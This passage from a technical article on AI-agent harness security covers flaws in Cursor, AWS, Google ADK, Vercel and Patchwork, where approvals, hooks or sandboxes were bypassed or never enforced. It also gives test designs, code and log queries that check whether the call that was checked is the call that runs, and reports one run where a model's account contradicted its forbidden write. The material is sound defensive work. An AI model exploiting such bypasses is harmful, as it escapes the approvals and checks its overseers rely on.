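Cursor's 2025 flaw is a clearer case of a target that changed after approval. Users approve an MCP configuration that tells Cursor which program to start in order to reach a tool. In versions 1.2.4 and below, someone who could edit that configuration in a shared project could replace the approved program with another. Cursor would run the new program without asking again, according to MITRE's CVE record *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (1 August 2025). Cursor fixed this in version 1.3.

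Check Point Research reported that Cursor tied the user's trust to the configuration's name and didn't check whether the command had changed. This is the same mistake as storing an approval under a call's identifier. Comparing the configuration with a digest of the approved version would have exposed the edit.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists exploitation as "none" in the CVE records for both Cursor flaws. It made these entries in the first days of each record, so they do not cover later attacks. For the 2026 flaw, CISA made its assessment about 15 minutes after the record appeared, according to the timestamps in MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026).

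### Calls that no model had authorized

In August 2026, security researchers Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi presented related flaws in agent software from AWS, Google and Vercel. The Hacker News (2026) reported that in each case the software accepted data that looked like a tool call or an approval without verifying where it came from. These flaws are separate from time-of-check to time-of-use gaps because the software never made a valid check that could become outdated. Kumar likewise excludes a forged confirmation in Google's ADK because no person had approved anything.

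The AWS flaw, CVE-2026-18830, was in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a managed service for running agents. Before 31 July 2026, a logged-in user could submit a tool call directly, and the service could run it without invoking the model. AWS now rejects such calls on its servers, and customers don't have to do anything.

The open-source Python version of Strands Agents still contained a similar shortcut on 5 August. AWS considers this the customer's responsibility and has documented the behavior instead of changing it. The shortcut is dangerous only if an application lets untrusted users supply or alter the agent's message history. Developers who use Strands should therefore have the application build that history itself.

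CVE-2026-18236 affected the Python version of Google's ADK before 2.5.0. Someone who could insert events into an agent's session history could forge a person's approval of a sensitive tool call. Since version 2.5.0, released on 16 July, ADK checks that the tool and arguments in a confirmation match the original call. The same release fixed another flaw, which the CVE doesn't cover. In an optional mode for resuming runs, a user's message could trigger a tool directly.

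Vercel's flaws were in two packages that connect its AI SDK to the coding agents Codex and OpenCode. Untrusted code already running inside the agent's sandbox could call tools outside it. Vercel fixed this on 10 July in version 1.0.29 of the Codex package and 1.0.28 of the OpenCode package. Each request now needs a one-time authorization that matches a tool and input the model produced. The Hacker News found errors in both CVE records, CVE-2026-64650 and CVE-2026-64651, so Vercel's advisories are a more reliable source for the version numbers.

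The fixes from Google and Vercel compare one call with another, much as a call record does. If a harness made its record from a forged call, the checked call and the executed call would have the same digest, so comparing them would not detect the forgery. The harness therefore also has to confirm that the call came from the model.

If the model never runs, instructions in the system prompt have no effect, but a guardrail next to the tool can still block a forged payment that exceeds the company's limit.

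## Testing that the checked call is the call that runs

An acceptance test can show that a particular installation works if it compares the call record with what the tool received. A vendor's fix or a sound design doesn't show this, because a company adds its own hooks, settings and tools. Someone other than the builder should run the test, since builders tend to test the cases they had in mind. The test is worth repeating after every update to the harness, a hook or a tool.

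### A denial that stopped nothing

Patchwork is an audit tool that applies a user's policies to coding agents and logs their actions. According to Patchwork's *Security Advisory*, its hook for Claude Code logged denials but did not enforce them until a fix on 16 April 2026 (version 0.6.4). The unenforced rules included bans on reading credentials and running destructive commands. Patchwork was also supposed to deny a call after an internal error, but those denials failed too.

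The hook returned `"allow": false`, but Claude Code doesn't recognise that field, so it treated the response as no decision. Such calls still go through Anthropic's normal permission checks, so a user's own settings could have stopped some of the calls that Patchwork had tried to deny.

Patchwork's developers had tested the policy engine and the hook's output, but they had not tested whether Claude Code stopped a denied call. They found the fault in a routine review of the log, where the same call had a "denied" entry at 19:55:42 and a "completed" entry one second later. Searching the log for denied calls that had also completed would have revealed the fault much earlier. After the fix, the developers attempted six forbidden actions, such as reading an SSH key, and confirmed that Claude Code blocked them all.

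Other indirect evidence can mislead in the same way. An HTTP success status shows that a server answered the request, but not which arguments the tool used. The model's own account can also mislead. In one run in *Approval Laundering*, the model wrote that it wouldn't use its permission to read a file as a way to write to another, but the read command had already made the forbidden write because its name resolved to a different program.

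### A tool that records what it receives

The tester replaces the real tool with a harmless one that writes down its arguments. Kumar did this with the mock transfers, and judged each trial by the arguments in the tool's ledger. For the payment example, the recording tool could look like this:

```python
import json, os

LEDGER = "/srv/recorder/ledger.jsonl"

def pay(**args):                        # same name and schema as the real tool
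    with open(LEDGER, "a") as ledger:
        ledger.write(json.dumps(args) + "\n")
        ledger.flush()
        os.fsync(ledger.fileno())       # keeps the line if the machine crashes
    return {"status": "paid"}

def compare(record_args, expected_payments):
    with open(LEDGER) as ledger:
        received = [json.loads(line) for line in ledger]
    assert len(received) == expected_payments
    for args in received:
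        assert canonical(args) == canonical(record_args)
```

Each test starts with an empty ledger. `compare` checks the number of payments as well as their contents, because a correct payment that runs twice is also a failure. The recorder should run in its own process, under a user account whose files the agent and the harness can't write to.

Replacing the tool also removes any defaults the real one adds, such as a currency when the call omits it. To catch these defaults, the tester can keep the real payment tool and point it at a fake bank server that logs each request before parsing it.

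The tester should also confirm that the test can fail. They can switch off the digest comparison in a copy of the harness and use a hook to change the amount to 4,500 after the check. If the test still passes, it isn't detecting changes made after the check.

The guardrail's log should also contain an entry for every test call. In Wang's failed attempt to test Codex, the program accepted the hook's configuration but never ran the hook for either a shell command or a file write. A tester who counted only denials that failed would have found none, because the hook never denied anything.

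### The cases and their expected results

In the table below, the call record contains a payment of 450 euros to Norvik AS, account 1111, with an operation identifier. The company's limit is 500 euros, and a manager has to approve the payment. In the two rewrite cases, the guardrail changes the call before the manager sees it.

| Case | What the tester does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged call | Approves the payment | One payment, identical to the record |
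| Denied call | Rejects the payment | No payment |
| Changed field | After approval, changes the amount to 4,500; repeats this for every other field in the record, one at a time | No payment each time |
| No approval | Sends the payment of 4,500 directly | No payment |
| Rewritten fields | Proposes 300 GBP, which a guardrail converts at 1.15 | One payment of 345 EUR, with all other fields intact |
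| Removed field | Adds the forger's account number, which a guardrail removes | One payment, to account 1111 |
| Expired approval | Moves the test clock past the expiry time | No payment, and a new request for approval |
| Used approval | Presents one approval twice, then from two servers at once | One payment per approval |
| Wrong scope | Presents the approval from another agent or session | No payment |
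| Harmful outside change | After approval, changes the supplier's account to 2222 | No payment, and a new request that shows the change |
| Harmless outside change | After approval, adds a comment to the supplier's record | One payment, unless the team chose a strict version check |
| Crash before payment | Stops the harness just before it pays, then restarts it | At most one payment, and a status that matches the ledger |
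| Crash after payment | Stops the harness before it saves the receipt, then restarts it | One payment, with the status "paid" |

The "changed field" case needs a separate test for each stage listed in the audit where software can edit the call after the check, such as a later hook, the queue or the saved run. The "no approval" case matters because if the larger payment runs without approval, the "changed field" test can't show whether the approval was misused.

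Test results should show the expected outcome beside the actual one. *AgentWall* (2026), a paper on a safety layer for agents that run on a user's own machine, includes a table that does this for nine actions. Eight decisions were as expected, but AgentWall denied a command to delete a temporary folder when it should have asked the user. Being too strict also counts as a failure. However, the table covers only the decisions, not the calls that ran, and Patchwork's decisions were also correct.

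### Forcing a change or a crash at the right moment

The tester has plenty of time to edit the call or the supplier's record while the call waits for approval. The gap between a final check and a database write may last less than a millisecond, so the tester has to pause the harness there and make the change. When Zheng and colleagues did this, a lock sometimes blocked the other program's change. If the change was still blocked after 250 milliseconds, their test recorded that it had missed the gap. Without such a record, a test could pass because the change didn't happen in time.

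A live model may make calls in a different order each time. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), a study of duplicate actions by agents, therefore ties each fault to the nth call with a given tool and arguments. For example, the third payment to Norvik AS could fail however many records the agent read first. It is simpler to save a model's proposed tool calls once and replay them, which also avoids paying to run the model in every test.

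Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, used saved proposals to test how a harness handled crashes and repeated requests. The target system recorded what happened separately from the harness's log. In 200 trials, the full version of Xu's harness never repeated an action, while each of three simpler versions repeated one in 117.

The crash cases in the table also compare the harness's status with the ledger, because counting duplicates isn't enough. Xu also switched off reconciliation, the step in which a restarted harness queries the target for the action's outcome. There were still no duplicates, but after all 100 crashes that followed a completed action, the harness couldn't determine whether the action had taken place, so for a payment, someone would have to phone the bank.

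For these cases, the recorder must be able to look up a payment by its operation identifier and should treat a repeated identifier as the real bank would. If the bank doesn't accept identifiers, the test should expect the harness to stop and report the payment as uncertain. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* explains that the bank's records can't show whether the payment will go through while a request is still on its way.

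### What repetition can show

If results vary at random, for example because a live model writes the calls, a series of clean trials puts an upper limit on the failure rate. With no failures in *n* independent trials, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, is

z² / (n + z²), where z = 1.96.

For 20 trials, the limit is 3.84 / 23.84, or about 16%. A path that fails once in ten payments could pass this test. It takes 381 trials without a failure to bring the limit below 1%. Other methods give different numbers (an exact one-sided 95% bound needs 299 trials), so the tester should choose a method before starting.

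The formula assumes the trials don't influence each other, so each one should start in a clean environment with a new session, unlike Wang's runs.

Repeating a test adds little when the code is deterministic. If a validator sets the currency to pounds whenever a payment lacks one, a single test with such a payment reveals the fault, while 381 tests with payments already in euros would miss it. If a call record has eight fields and software can edit it at four points after the check, testing each field at each point once takes 32 trials and reveals far more than repeating one of those trials 381 times. Xu ran 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems, but they came from only 42 distinct proposals, so the large total provides little evidence about other kinds of calls.

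Timing faults occur at random in ordinary use, but repeating a test is a poor way to find them. With randomly timed changes, the highest failure rate Zheng and colleagues found was 0.2%. At that rate, 381 trials would miss the fault 47% of the time (0.998³⁸¹ ≈ 0.47). Forcing the change to happen between the check and the call exposes the fault immediately.

### How a test can miscount

Wang's draft contains an example of a scoring error. In one scenario, a run should have counted as a failure if an approved test command read a file outside the approval, but the scoring program also required that Claude Code had denied no call in the run. In four of the 20 runs, one call read the file and Claude Code denied a different call, so the program scored those runs as safe.

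Wang found the error by checking a sample of runs by hand and investigating the one case where the manual result differed from the program's. The corrected program looks for a call that read the file and that Claude Code didn't deny. The correction raised the measured failure rate from 80% (16 of 20) to 100%, and it required no new runs because Wang had kept the logs.

The review wasn't a strong check of the scoring, since the reviewer could see the program's verdict for each run. It would be better to hide the verdicts and also test the scoring program on invented logs with known answers, including one with a forbidden payment followed by an unrelated denial.

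A test can also overcount failures. In Wang's scenario with the substituted program, Claude Code ran a command of the same name at startup, and Wang had to exclude that run from the results. A unique operation identifier in each test payment lets the tester match every line in the ledger to the call that caused it.

### Logs and alerts in production

An acceptance test covers only the version of the software tested, so production logs should allow the same comparison for every call. They should record the model's proposal, the digest of the call record, the final verdict with its policy version, any approval, the time of dispatch, the arguments the tool received, and the outcome. Each entry should carry the same call identifier. The tool's side should write its own entry, because the harness's record of what it sent may be wrong.

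With one final verdict per call in `decisions` and the tool's entries in `executions`, this query finds three kinds of fault:

```sql
SELECT x.call_id, d.verdict
FROM executions x
LEFT JOIN decisions d ON d.call_id = x.call_id
WHERE d.verdict IS DISTINCT FROM 'allow'
   OR d.args_digest IS DISTINCT FROM x.args_digest;
```

The test returns calls that ran after being denied, ran without a check, or ran with arguments that had changed after the check. Any such call should stop the agent and alert a person.

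Anthropic's list of hook events for Claude Code includes `PermissionDenied`, but that event covers only denials by the auto mode classifier, so a log built on it would miss denials by the company's own hooks. `PostToolUse` runs only after a call succeeds, so the log should also include `PostToolUseFailure` to catch a denied payment that could reach the bank and then time out. The developer should first check whether `PostToolUseFailure` also occurs for blocked calls, which would cause false alarms.

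Other conditions need an alert too:

| What the logs show | What to do |
|---|---|
| Two payments with the same operation identifier | Stop retries and contact the bank |
| A dispatched payment without an outcome after a few minutes | Look it up at the bank before any retry |
| A hook that timed out, crashed or returned unknown fields | Stop calls that depend on that hook |
| A sudden rise in refusals because of changed digests | Look for a recent update, then for an attack |
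| A payment at the bank without a log entry | Treat it as unauthorized until someone explains it |

The last condition requires regular comparison with the bank's own records. *Mandato* (2026), a proposal for enforcing signed permissions on agents, plans to measure what share of the calls seen at the tool also have a log entry, including while parts of the system restart or fail. It sets a target of 100% and counts any gap as a defect, but reports no results yet.

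An alert for repeated calls would miss much of the harm that follows a partial failure. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied agents that write several actions into one block of code, then rewrite the block and continue if it fails partway. They estimate that 24.6% of such partial failures led to a harmful recovery. A search for repeated calls found 75% of the duplicated actions but only 41% of all the harm, which also included deleted data and an order for the wrong product. Finding the rest requires comparing the final state with what the user asked for.

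The company can also send a forbidden test payment through the production path every day, with the recording tool at the end. If the recording tool receives the payment, the guardrail has stopped working.

### What the checks cost

Most of these checks take very little time compared with a model's response, unless a second model does the checking. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026), on protecting agents with signatures, measured checks both with and without a second model. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026), on auditing what agents do, reports that in a real product, logging to a database took longer than the cryptography.

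| Check | Delay per check | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Hash and signature | about 0.2 ms | *Authenticated Workflows* |
| Decision by fixed rules | 0.2 ms on average, in nine tests | *AgentWall* |
| Scan for sensitive content | 3.68 ms (median) | *Persona-Execution Separation* |
| Audit entry in a database | 6.34 ms (median) | *Persona-Execution Separation* |
| Check by a language model | 150–500 ms | *Authenticated Workflows* |

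In the product, the checks added well under 0.2% to the total time. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into fixed checks, tested a rebuilt version of an earlier system in which a language model instead reads the conversation before every call. Simulations with it took 74% longer on average.

Protection against crashes adds more overhead. Xu's full harness completed about one seventh as many actions per second as the version without protection. No model ran during those trials, so the slowdown would be much less noticeable in an agent that waits several seconds for each proposal. The full harness also does not mark an action as complete until it has saved the evidence. When Xu made the evidence writes fail, 75 of 100 trials ended unresolved. That is acceptable for payments if someone can resolve them by hand, but a full disk could halt the whole system.

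How many legitimate calls the checks refuse depends heavily on how often the data changes. Zheng and colleagues ran 16 programs that constantly edited records, with 0.3 seconds between an agent's read and its write. A version check needlessly blocked 4.8% of the agent's attempts when 10% of the edits were harmless, and 45.5% when 70% were harmless.

After a guardrail refuses a tool call, the agent may still complete the user's action by proposing it again in an acceptable form. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026), a study of guardrails that mistake legitimate tool use for an attack, therefore follows each run to its final effect instead of stopping at the guardrail's decision. For the invoice agent, the measure is the number of legitimate invoices still unpaid when the run ends.

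Before it enforces a new check, a company can run the check on real calls and log the ones it would have refused. Those log entries should read "would deny", so that nobody thinks the harness stopped the calls.
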